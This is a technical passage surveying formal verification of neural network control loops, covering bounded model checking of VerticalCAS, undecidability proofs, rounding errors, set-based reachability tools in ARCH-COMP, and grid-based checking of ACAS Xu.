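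For interaction failures, a bigger limitation was the format in which the contest posed its questions. Ladner and colleagues explain that the format used since the second edition could not express a property that applies a network more than once, as even two steps of a closed loop do. Contestants worked around this by merging everything into one network. Cersyve, for example, built the plant and the controller into the network under test. Another team wanted to verify a database index in which one network's output selects the next network, much as the previous advisory does in VerticalCAS. The tools could not handle the switch conveniently or at all, so the team trained one larger network to replace the set. The proof then covers the replacement, not the original design, and misses any failure caused by switching. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, allows several networks in one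 question.

### Unrolling the loop

To search k steps, the engineer makes k copies of the network and the plant and feeds the state that leaves each copy into the next. The last constraint asserts that something goes wrong:

Start(x₀) and Step(x₀, x₁) and … and Step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (Unsafe(x₁) or … or Unsafe(xₖ))

Any solution is a complete counterexample, with a starting state and every state after it.

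In the earlier example of two altitude controllers, the deviation starts between −1 and 1, and the limit is now 10 in either direction. Each step multiplies the deviation by −1.4. At depth 6 the solver finds no violation, because no run gets beyond 7.53 in either direction. At depth 7 it returns a run that starts at 1 and ends at −10.54. Runs that start within about 0.949 of zero stay inside the limit at this depth.

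A "no violation" result at depth 6 does not reveal this, but a MILP solver can also maximise a quantity. If it maximised the deviation at each depth from 1 to 6, it would return 1.4, 1.96, 2.74, 3.84, 5.38 and 7.53. That growth would be a reason to search deeper.

The unrolled problem has four neurons per step, so seven steps give 28 neurons and about 268 million combinations of cases. Nearly all of these are impossible, because once the solver assumes that x₀ is positive, linear arithmetic fixes the sign of every later deviation and therefore the case of every neuron. Only two branches remain, one for each sign of x₀.

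VerticalCAS is harder to encode. Each of its nine networks has 100 ReLUs, so ten steps involve 1,000 if the encoding includes one network at each step. But the network that the previous advisory selects may not be known in advance. An encoding that includes all nine at every step has 9,000 ReLUs, plus variables for the switch between networks, the choice of the highest score and the pilot's acceleration.

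Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking safety over a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete (coNP is the counterpart of NP for questions of the form "is there no violation?"). Checking a single step is already that hard, so the extra steps do not move the problem into a harder class. However, unrolling k steps makes the problem k times larger, and exact methods can take time exponential in its size. Properties that mix "for every" and "for some" are harder in theory as well. An example is whether, whatever the pilot does for three seconds, some response afterwards still leads to safety. Checking such properties is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe puts it beyond NP.

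### What the searches found

In an early attempt, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues applied bounded model checking to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network's smooth neuron function was built from exponentials, so it had no exact two-case encoding. They used iSAT3, a solver that handles such functions by narrowing and splitting intervals. Simulating one 20-millisecond control step took ten rounds of a numerical method, which produced over 400 constraints when written out.

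With this encoding, a simple property took 2 seconds at depth 1, 95 seconds at depth 2 and 660 seconds at depth 3, which is three steps, or 0.06 seconds of balancing. At depth 4 the solver exceeded its 15-minute limit. Scheibler and colleagues then added routines to the solver that treated the whole network and the whole cart as single functions, which hid thousands of intermediate variables. With these routines, depth 3 took 0.4 seconds, and 500 steps, or ten seconds of balancing, took 75 seconds.

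The difficulty of the search depends on the property being checked. The simple property concerned which states the system could reach from a given range, so the solver mostly computed forwards. The longest search reported for a property that required reasoning backwards from a set of target states covers ten steps. The paper reports no failures of the controller and concludes that only short searches and very basic properties were feasible.

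Akintunde and colleagues did find violations, in the VerticalCAS benchmark. They compared two ways of handling the pilot. The first puts every choice of acceleration into one large program. The second writes a separate program for each sequence of choices, so there are 3ᵏ programs for k steps, and solves them one after another or on eight parallel processes. Each check concerned the state after exactly k seconds. These are the results for the one-after-another method on a desktop computer, for two of the four starting climb rates:

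| Step checked | Start at −19.5 ft/s | Start at −28.5 ft/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe, 0.7 s | Safe, 0.8 s |
| 2 | Safe, 5.4 s | Violation, 0.6 s |
| 3 | Safe, 26 s | Violation, 1.0 s |
| 4 | Safe, 110 s | Violation, 1.4 s |
| 5 | Safe, 434 s | Violation, 2.2 s |
| 6 | Safe, 2,174 s | Safe, 1,859 s |

Finding a violation takes a second or two, because the first program the solver tried had a solution. A proof has to rule out every program, and in the later rows each added step makes it take four or five times as long. At that rate, ten steps would have taken between one and two weeks. Eight parallel processes reduced the 2,174 seconds to 797. The single large program did worst and reached its two-hour limit at depth 4 for the slowest descent.

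In the last row, the aircraft that descends at 28.5 feet per second is inside the forbidden band from second 2 to second 5 and has left it by second 6. An engineer who checked only step 6 would get a correct proof but miss the violation, so the checks have to cover every step up to the horizon, as the formula above does.

Loose bounds caused much of the computation. At six steps the single program had 17,951 variables, about 3,000 per step, which is consistent with encoding all nine networks at every step. A later version of the tool computed tighter bounds on the state and the advisory, left out any network that could not be active, and skipped programs whose bounds already ruled out a violation. The ranking then reversed, with the single program becoming the fastest method in most cases, and the checks extended to ten steps. The hardest cases were starting states near the boundary between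 safe and unsafe, where the bounds became loose again.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends the technique to properties without a time limit, for systems of several agents whose networks carry a memory from step to step. LTL is linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "the deviation eventually settles". A finite run can't violate that requirement, since the system might settle later. But a run that returns to an earlier state can repeat forever, and a solver can search for one. This is called lasso search, after the shape of such a run. If each altitude controller corrected the whole deviation, the pair would give x' = −x, and the run 1, −1, 1 would prove that the deviation need not settle. The paper's other procedures are plain unrolling and a search for invariants.

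Akinwande and colleagues (2026) write that MILP encodings of the closed loop do not scale to large networks and cannot handle controllers whose activation functions have no exact encoding. They propose instead applying the VNN-COMP winners' branch-and-bound method to the closed loop.

### No algorithm covers every depth

Schilling and Zimmermann prove that when the number of steps k is unbounded, no algorithm can answer the same question for every ReLU controller, even if the plant is trivial and only stores the network's output as the next state.

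Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, and its memory is two counters, each holding a whole number. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one (leaving zero at zero), or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The last line is "stop". No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever stops.

The state of the closed loop is (p, c, d), where p is the current line number and c and d are the counters. The network has to compute the next state from this one. Its basic ingredient is a test for whether the machine is at line n:

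a = max(0, p − n + 1) − 2·max(0, p − n) + max(0, p − n − 1)

For whole numbers, a is 1 if p = n and 0 otherwise. The instructions follow easily, here in a slightly simplified form:

- To add one to c at line n, set c' = c + a and p' = p + a.
- To subtract one, set c' = max(0, c − a) and p' = p + a.
- To jump to line m if c is zero, compute z = max(0, a − c), which is 1 only if the machine is at line n and c = 0. Then set p' = p + a + z·(m − n − 1).

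The network evaluates the instructions for all lines at once and adds up the changes, but only the instruction at the current line contributes to the sum. Each step of the loop therefore performs one step of the program, and the loop reaches a state where p is the last line if and only if the program stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can decide for every closed loop whether it ever reaches a given set of states. A network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights is enough for this proof.

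The counters can grow forever, while a real aircraft stays within some range. Akintunde and colleagues prove undecidability using unlimited precision instead of unlimited size, by encoding a Turing machine's unlimited tape in two real numbers. A physical computer limits both size and precision, so its controller has finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle. But three 32-bit numbers already have 2⁹⁶ combinations, which is too many to check one by one.

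The theorem rules out a tool that always terminates with the right answer, but it doesn't make any particular controller unverifiable. The single altitude controller, for example, has a two-line proof that holds with no time limit. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that, for a class of plants that includes systems switching between several linear laws, a search that keeps increasing k eventually finds every violation. If there is no violation, the search may run forever.

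### Are most failures shallow?

Bounded search is a good trade-off if failures tend to appear after a few steps. Akintunde and colleagues say experience shows that they do. They cite earlier work on bounded model checking, which dealt mainly with hardware, and give no count of failures in learned controllers.

The first violations in the paper's experiment appear at the second or third step because the search starts with the aircraft close to the forbidden band and moving toward it. The aircraft starts 29 to 33 feet from the band and approaches it at 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second, so without any correction it would enter the band in less than two seconds. The early violations therefore support the claim less than they seem to.

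The original VerticalCAS problem is a counterexample because it requires the aircraft to be far enough apart only at the end of its 40 seconds. Every violation, including the failure with the slow pilot, is therefore exactly 40 steps long, no matter how bad the networks are.

Depth also depends on how quickly an error grows. The two altitude controllers together correct 2.4 times the deviation, and a deviation of 1 passes 10 at step 7. With a correction of 2.05 times, this would take 48 steps, and with 2.01 times, it would take 232. Ordinary testing would soon expose the failure at 2.4 but could easily miss the one at 2.01. So the failures that remain after testing are probably deeper than average, and engineers most need a verifier for those. The failures that bounded tools have already found are poor evidence of how deep the remaining ones are, because these tools can't find failures beyond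 their step limit.

The time covered by a fixed number of steps depends on how often the controller acts. One step is a second in VerticalCAS and 20 milliseconds in the cart-pole system. If a controller acts twice as often, the same physical failure takes twice as many steps to reach.

An engineer can make failures detectable in fewer steps by widening the set of starting states. If the two altitude controllers may start anywhere between −10 and 10, the solver finds a violation in one step, from 8 to −11.2. However, some starting states may never occur in operation, so a violation from one of them may be a false alarm.

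The claim is reasonable for gross errors near dangerous states but weak for interaction failures in which each component adds a little to a growing error, because such failures can take arbitrarily many steps to appear.

### When rounding changes the answer

An exact solver's result applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but computers round. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A network whose output must not exceed 0.6 could pass or fail depending on the order of addition, which varies between processors.

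A rounding error in the sixteenth digit is harmless in many systems, but in VerticalCAS it can change which advisory the controller chooses when "climb" and "descend" have nearly equal scores. The aircraft then accelerates in the opposite direction, and the real run diverges from the one the solver examined.

The solver also introduces rounding errors. Akintunde and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, which by default accepts a constraint as satisfied if it is off by up to one millionth. Loose bounds can magnify such errors. In the inequality y ≤ u·δ, if u is a million and the solver accepts δ = 0.000001 as zero, a neuron that should be off can output 1. The 2020 version of their paper also gives the altitude in the violation at step 3 as −97.719, whereas the equations give −97.725. Both values are well inside the forbidden band, so the violation still holds. But the difference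 is thousands of times larger than the tolerance, which is a good reason to recompute any counterexample independently.

Kaulen and colleagues encountered the problem on a larger scale in 2025. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another, so they scored the contest twice, once accepting only exact violations and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Excluding SobolBox, a sampling tool that does not claim to produce sound proofs, the total number of wrong or unsupported answers in the main track rose from 7 to 58 when the tolerance was added.

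That increase doesn't mean the tools made 51 more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues point out that, with a tolerance, one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample that violates only the relaxed version. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on their chosen software, which also rounds.

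A tool can protect its proofs from rounding errors by rounding outwards. iSAT3 rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its intervals always contain the true value. The intervals widen as calculations accumulate, and for 500 steps of the cart-pole system Scheibler and colleagues needed numbers with 1,024 bits instead of the usual 64. PyRAT's developers also claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic. A precaution that takes less computation is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example a separation of 101 feet instead of 100. This helps with small errors in position, but not with rounding that reverses an advisory, unless the model also allows either advisory whenever the scores are close.

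Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs, because an engineer can run them on the software that will fly. To test the proofs, the contest includes problems with known answers, such as Manino's logic networks and SoundnessBench. Every problem in SoundnessBench has a well-hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof probably points to a bug in the tool. A stronger remedy, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would expose errors in the solver's reasoning, but the engineer would still have to show that the network in the proof and the rounded one on the aircraft choose the same advisories.

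## Enclosing the reachable states step by step

An exact search has to consider every combination of neuron cases, and the combinations can multiply with each step of the loop. Set-based reachability usually takes less work but is less precise. At each step, the tool computes an over-approximation, or enclosure, such as a box, of the states the loop could be in.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short proof by induction that this method is sound. The first enclosure is the set of starting states. Each later enclosure contains every successor of every state in the previous one, so it contains every state the system can reach at that step. If no enclosure up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, no run reaches one within the horizon, and the verdict is "safe".

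If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the alarm may be false, so the tool can look for a concrete run that violates the property. If it finds one, the verdict is "unsafe". If it doesn't, the verdict is "unknown", which, as Xie and Alanwar point out, carries no information.

### How a safe controller raises a false alarm

The simplest enclosure is an interval for each variable. The tool passes these intervals through a network by computing the smallest and largest values each weighted sum can take, then replacing any negative endpoint with zero at each ReLU. For the single altitude controller with x between −1 and 1, this gives the exact range of u, from −1.2 to 1.2.

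The error comes one operation later, when the tool adds the intervals for x and u as if they were unrelated and gets [−2.2, 2.2] instead of the true [−0.2, 0.2]. Each further step multiplies the enclosure by 2.2, so it grows to ±4.84 and then ±10.65. If the limit is 10, the tool reports a possible violation at step 3, although the true deviation is at most 0.008.

A better verifier for the network alone would not help, since the range of u is already exact. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, describe this as a general weakness of early methods, which computed the controller's output range and passed it to a separate tool for the plant. Each tool's bounds were tight for its own model, but the combined bounds became loose after a few control steps.

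### Linear bounds

The remedy is to use a description of u that still depends on x. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) compares bounding the effects of the plant and network separately with bounding their combined effect. For the combined bound, a tool can use CROWN, which encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The neuron's output then lies below the straight line that joins its values at l and u, and above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the altitude controller with x between −1 and 1, this gives

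αx ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−αx ≤ h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

CROWN starts from the output and substitutes backwards. Here the output is x' = x − 1.2h₁ + 1.2h₂. For an upper bound, the tool replaces h₂ with its upper line, because its coefficient is positive, and h₁ with its lower line, because its coefficient is negative. The lower bound uses the opposite lines. The result is

(0.4 − 1.2α)·x − 0.6 ≤ x' ≤ (0.4 − 1.2α)·x + 0.6

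The x from the plant and the x from the network now combine before the tool takes the worst case. With α = 1/3 they cancel, and x' lies between −0.6 and 0.6. Repeating the calculation gives these ranges:

| Step | True range | Separate intervals | Linear bounds, α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.2 | ±2.2 | ±0.6 |
| 2 | ±0.04 | ±4.84 | ±0.36 |
| 3 | ±0.008 | ±10.65 | ±0.216 |

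The linear bounds are still far from exact, but they shrink, so they never come near the limit. In a deeper network the tool repeats the substitution layer by layer until the bounds depend only on the input. These bounds suit much larger networks than exact encodings do because they take little computation, which Li and colleagues compare to that of one backward pass in training.

The slope α has a large effect on the enclosure. With α = 1, the single controller's enclosure grows by 40% a step and passes 10 at step 7, exactly matching the ranges that the two altitude controllers together really reach. A tool with badly chosen slopes would therefore compute the same sets for a safe loop and an unsafe one. With good slopes, the single controller's enclosure shrinks to 0.6 of its size at each step, while the pair's grows by 40% even with its best slope, α = 0. A simulation from x = 1 confirms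 that the pair's violation is real. α,β-CROWN can adjust such slopes automatically.

### Keeping the links between variables

With several state variables, the enclosure should also record how they depend on one another. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting states form a square. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. If the tool draws a new box around the previous one at every step, then after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true square is back where it started. This growth, known as the wrapping effect, occurs even without a neural network.

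A zonotope avoids it. It consists of a centre plus a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Two vectors describe the square, and to turn the square the tool only has to turn the vectors, which causes no error. The weighted sums inside a network are just as exact. A ReLU is not, so every neuron that could be in either case adds a new coefficient for its approximation error. For the altitude controller, a standard choice of zonotope gives

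x' = −0.2x − 0.3ε₁ + 0.3ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ lie between −1 and 1. The range is ±0.8, wider than with the best linear bounds, but the first term is exactly the true motion and each error has a symbol of its own.

The list of symbols grows at every step, so tools periodically merge some of them, which loses the dependencies between variables that those symbols recorded. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for networks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of coefficients, so they can have curved shapes.

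### Through the plant

Between two actions of the controller, the plant usually follows differential equations. For example, in the single pendulum benchmark from the ARCH-COMP competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the angle θ from upright obeys θ'' = 2 sin θ + 8T, where T is the torque that the network commands. The tool has to enclose every solution that starts in the current set.

Most tools do this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, θ − θ³/6 differs from sin θ by at most 0.00026. For angles between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.0083, 32 times as large, because it grows with the fifth power of the width. A wide enclosure therefore makes the next approximation worse, which widens the enclosure further. The computed set can then explode within a few steps even though the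 real system is settling down.

The network and the plant also need a common format. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that when Taylor models are pushed directly through a network, linear ones are often too loose and higher-order ones often take too much computation. Its method makes CROWN's upper and lower lines parallel, so that the network's output is again a linear polynomial plus an interval. The two lines for the altitude controller are already parallel. CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool from the α,β-CROWN group, also combines CROWN's bounds with Taylor models of the plant.

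The interval part of a Taylor model does not record how x and u are related. Take α = 0.5, and let s be the starting deviation. After one step the model is x = −0.2s + r, where r lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The polynomial part is the true deviation, and r is over-approximation. At the next step the plant passes r on unchanged and the network contributes −1.2r. If r has its own symbol, as in a zonotope, the two terms combine to −0.2r, which is at most 0.12 in magnitude. If r is only an interval, the tool has to add the two bounds, 0.6 and 0.72, to get 1.32. The second step adds a new error of 0.48 in either case, so the total is 0.60 with the symbol and 1.80 without it. The [−2.2, 2.2] problem thus recurs in the accumulated error. Some tools counter it by moving the interval part back into the polynomial. Zhang and colleagues list one such technique, shrink wrapping, for the tool Verisig 2.0.

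Even when the analysis keeps every link, combinations of controllers that are close to an interaction failure without having one are among the hardest to prove safe, because errors can build up more. Suppose each step adds an error of at most d. The single altitude controller multiplies old errors by −0.2 at each step, so the total never exceeds 1.25d. Two controllers that together correct 1.99 times the deviation are still stable, but they multiply old errors by −0.99, so the total can approach 100d.

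### Other ways to limit the error

Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor expansion with a Chebyshev approximation, which fits the polynomial to the whole interval. A Taylor expansion matches a function closely at one point, but an enclosure needs a polynomial that is accurate across a whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the function's true range, and higher degrees make it even wider. The Chebyshev enclosure of the same degree is 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

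The difference can change a verdict. On an oscillator whose damping contains a similar fraction, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 of 100 and the verdict was "unknown". The Chebyshev version proved the same property for all 100 steps, so the Taylor result was a false alarm. The gains in closed loops are usually much smaller than in the isolated function. At degree 4, the new method widened the largest provable starting set by between 7% and 22% on three families of systems without neural networks, and by up to 67% on a benchmark with smooth neural controllers. The method brings no benefit for ReLU networks. The proofs cover a discrete-time version of each plant, so a proof for the continuous plant would need a further error bound.

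Zhang and colleagues' tool, DeepNNC, treats the state at a chosen time as a single function of the starting state instead of passing sets from step to step. It simulates the system from selected starting points and bounds the values in between with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the result can change as the starting state changes. They report that it runs on average 37 to 768 times as fast as three earlier tools. The guarantee holds only if the constant is large enough, and a safe constant can be much larger than necessary. For the altitude controller, the true constant is 0.2 per step, but a bound derived from separate constants for the plant and network is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, the same factor as with intervals.

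*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes a safety value for each state instead of carrying a set of states forward. When the controller is too complex to optimise exactly, the method bounds the controller's output separately at each state, which keeps most of the dependence of u on x. For example, if a sensor misreads the altitude deviation by at most e, the next deviation is within 1.2e of −0.2x. Safety values are usually computed on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

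### Splitting the starting set

When a tool returns "unknown", it can split the starting set and analyse each piece. For the altitude controller with linear bounds, one split at zero is enough. In each half, every neuron has only one possible case, so the bounds are exact.

Splitting helps plain intervals much less, because the width of every piece still grows by a factor of 2.2 at each step. To keep all the enclosures within the limit of 10, a tool would need 266 pieces for ten steps and about 705,000 for twenty. The number of pieces can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon. It also grows exponentially with the number of variables, since cutting the range of each of n variables into ten parts produces 10ⁿ pieces.

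Good tools therefore choose where to split. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies each variable's slope in the linear bound by the width of its range and splits the variable with the largest product. A graphics processor can then handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) combines splitting with Lipschitz bounds and can reduce the error to any chosen level. In practice the engineer also sets a time limit, and if it runs out first, the verdict remains "unknown".

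### What four tools proved in 2026

The ARCH-COMP competition is the best public record of how these methods perform on closed loops. Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons in five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs.

The table shows some of the results. It leaves out immrax, which analyses a different kind of feedback. Times are for completed proofs, and "no proof" means that the tool returned "unknown" or reported no successful result.

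| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| CartPole | 227 s, smaller starting set | No proof | No proof |

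No tool is best on every problem. CORA is about a hundred times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it has no proof for the double pendulum. CROWN-Reach verifies the double pendulum in about a minute after splitting the starting set into 225 pieces. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, so the difference in their verification times comes from their training.

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The network must bring the drone to a target altitude within five seconds, or 50 control steps. At the start, three positions and three speeds can each vary by 0.4 in either direction. CROWN-Reach split this starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost 58 minutes to prove the property. JuliaReach proved it only for a set one hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain variables, so its proof covers a trillionth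 of the original volume.

The docking task has a simpler plant, with four state variables, but nobody has fully solved it. The spacecraft must keep its speed at or below 0.2 + 0.002054·d for 40 seconds, where d is its distance from the target. CORA's simulations look stable, but the reachable set it computes grows explosively. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The starting set probably contributes too. At its closest and fastest corner, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure error of less than 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the speed at that corner to 0.198, far below the limit.

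In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole and hold it almost perfectly still between the eighth and the tenth second. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to chain 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures looser. Simple arithmetic supports this, since an enclosure that widens by a net 1% at each step is 145 times as wide after 500 steps. CORA's proof covers a starting set 40% as wide as the original in each of four variables, or 2.6% of the original volume.

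A year earlier, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same benchmarks and listed the same four tools and a fifth, NNV. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the verdicts of the four returning tools have hardly changed since then. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting the time for its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

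### The same pendulum, safe and unsafe

The single pendulum shows how much a verdict can depend on timing. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians, with a small speed away from upright. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant between readings. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that this system is safe.

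immrax assumes that the network adjusts the torque continuously, and with that assumption the property fails. A simulation from the upper corner of the starting set has not entered the safe range after half a second. The plant, the network and the starting states are all the same. One plausible reason is that a held torque is always based on a slightly earlier state, when the pendulum was falling towards upright more slowly, so it pushes a little harder than a continuously updated one would.

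The effect is reversed for the pair of altitude controllers, which are safe under continuous feedback but diverge when sampled. An engineer therefore can't assume that either kind of timing is safer. A proof for continuous feedback doesn't carry over to a sampled controller, and neither does a counterexample. Making a network act more often also requires a new proof, even if its weights stay the same.

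### Several networks and one pilot

VerticalCAS is the only benchmark in the competition that switches between several networks, so it comes closest to testing for interaction failures. CORA and JuliaReach don't support such a system, so their developers wrote custom code for it. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's outputs at each step and checks that every state in the enclosure leads to the same advisory. The analysis then stays simple because only one network can be active next. If some states led to "climb" and others to "descend", the tool would have to follow both branches, and the order of the networks would start to matter.

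All three tools also fixed the pilot's behaviour in advance, although the property covers every permitted sequence of accelerations. With the middle acceleration, all three found the system safe for starting climb rates of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second and unsafe for −25.5 and −28.5. With the "worst" acceleration, which only CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed, the proof succeeds only for −19.5. Each proof took less than half a second. The earlier run with an acceleration of g/4 showed that the full property fails for −22.5, despite the proof with the middle acceleration.

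The tools could instead treat the acceleration as a range, from g/4 to g/3 for a climb. After three seconds, this alone would add 12 feet to an altitude range that was 4 feet wide at the start. A wider enclosure is more likely to contain states with different advisories, so covering the pilot's possible accelerations makes it harder to follow the switching between advisories. The tools understandably simplified both sides of the interaction between pilot and networks.

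The violations are sound, because one pilot who breaks the property is enough to disprove it. CROWN-Reach found all of its VerticalCAS violations by random simulation, without using any enclosure. The other violations in the competition also came from individual runs, several of which started with every variable at its highest value. CORA and JuliaReach then enclose such a run to make sure that numerical error did not produce the violation. The tools use individual runs to find violations because a set with extra states in it can't show by itself that a bad state is reachable.

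Set-based tools are good at proving that a small system has no interaction failure within the horizon, but they find failures only about as well as the simulator attached to them. A simulator that follows one fixed strategy will usually miss a failure that needs one particular sequence of pilot responses. If the enclosures cover all the sequences and overlap the unsafe states, the result is only "unknown". The overlap still narrows the search by identifying the starting states and steps that remain undecided. α,β-CROWN uses this when it splits a domain. Li and colleagues describe how it searches again for counterexamples inside each undecided piece, where a rare violation takes up a larger share of the states and is easier to find.

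## Covering every state and removing the time limit

An enclosure follows one set of starting states for a fixed number of steps. The most direct way to remove both limits is to check every state. Position and speed are real numbers, so the engineer must first divide the range of each variable into cells. With 100 cells per variable, a plant with four variables has 10⁸ cells, and a computer that checks a million cells a second can check them all in under two minutes. Two such plants together have eight variables and 10¹⁶ cells, and the same computer would need more than 300 years.

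The number of cells grows more slowly when components share variables, as interacting components usually do. For VerticalCAS, 100 cells each for altitude difference and climb rate, 40 values of τ and nine previous advisories make 3.6 million cells. If the intruder also carried VerticalCAS, the model would need the intruder's climb rate and previous advisory too, but the two aircraft would share the altitude difference and τ. That makes 3.2 billion cells, 900 times as many, but far fewer than the 13 trillion needed for two copies that share no variables.

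### Why the usual shortcuts work less well

Model checkers for hardware and software rarely visit every state, because they can often show that many states are equivalent. If a system contains n identical components, states that differ only by swapping those components are equivalent, and the checker needs to visit only one of them. This can reduce the number of states to check by a factor of up to n!. Learned controllers may lack this symmetry. When one network receives the positions of several robots in fixed input slots, training gives each slot its own weights, so swapping two robots may change the output even though the situation is the same. A network that steers an aircraft may likewise turn left in one encounter but fail to turn right in its mirror image. A checker can still rely on symmetry that ordinary code enforces before the network runs. For example, the collision-avoidance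 system ACAS Xu receives the other aircraft's position and heading only in relative terms, which reduces eight variables to five.

Another shortcut, for processes that take turns, is to explore only one order of two steps that don't affect each other, since both orders lead to the same state. Controllers that share a plant rarely have such steps. In the earlier example of two switching networks, N₁ sets a' = 2b and b' = 0, and N₂ sets a' = 0 and b' = 2a. From a = 1, b = 0, running N₂ and then N₁ gives (4, 0), but running N₁ and then N₂ gives (0, 0). A checker that explored only one order could miss the growth.

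Predicate abstraction replaces the state with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as "is the counter above zero?". In ordinary programs, the questions usually come from the conditions in the code. A ReLU network also has conditions, one per neuron, but a VerticalCAS network has 100 of them, and they may not match any question an engineer would ask about an aircraft. Useful questions have to come from the physics of the plant.

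### Searching forwards and backwards

A forward search begins with the cells that contain starting states, finds the cells each can lead to, and repeats until no new cell appears. There are finitely many cells, so the search always ends, and the result holds for runs of any length. But the states in one cell may land in several cells, and the search has to follow them all, so it can raise false alarms, as an enclosure can.

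A backward search starts from the unsafe states and finds the states that lead to them. For the single altitude controller, x' = −0.2x, so a deviation of 10 can only have come from −50, and −50 only from 250. These predecessors move away from the starting range of −1 to 1. If the aircraft can't be more than 40 from its assigned altitude, −50 is impossible, so the search ends after one step with a proof of safety. For the two controllers together, 10 comes from −7.14, which comes from 5.10, and the seventh step back reaches −0.949, which is inside the starting range.

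Neither search has to analyze the inside of the network if every state in a cell gets the same action. An engineer can ensure this by rounding the state before it reaches the network. The network then behaves like a large lookup table, and the verifier only has to run it once for each cell.

### ACAS Xu, first the networks and then the loop

ACAS Xu, a variant of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs. Its designers computed a large table of advice, and researchers compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to either side.

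In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked properties of these networks one decision at a time. One property requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network that satisfies it could still turn the wrong way or reverse the turn a second later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole loop avoids collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range, and fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally when τ is zero.

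The search rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. It divides the collision states along the same lines:

4 position squares × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces

The final factor of 2 separates aircraft that stay at the same altitude from aircraft that are closing vertically. For each piece, the search does the following:

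1. It reverses one second of flight under the advisory in question. Motion under a fixed advisory is linear, so the set of earlier states is exact.
2. It lists the rounded states that overlap this set and runs the five networks that could have been active in each.
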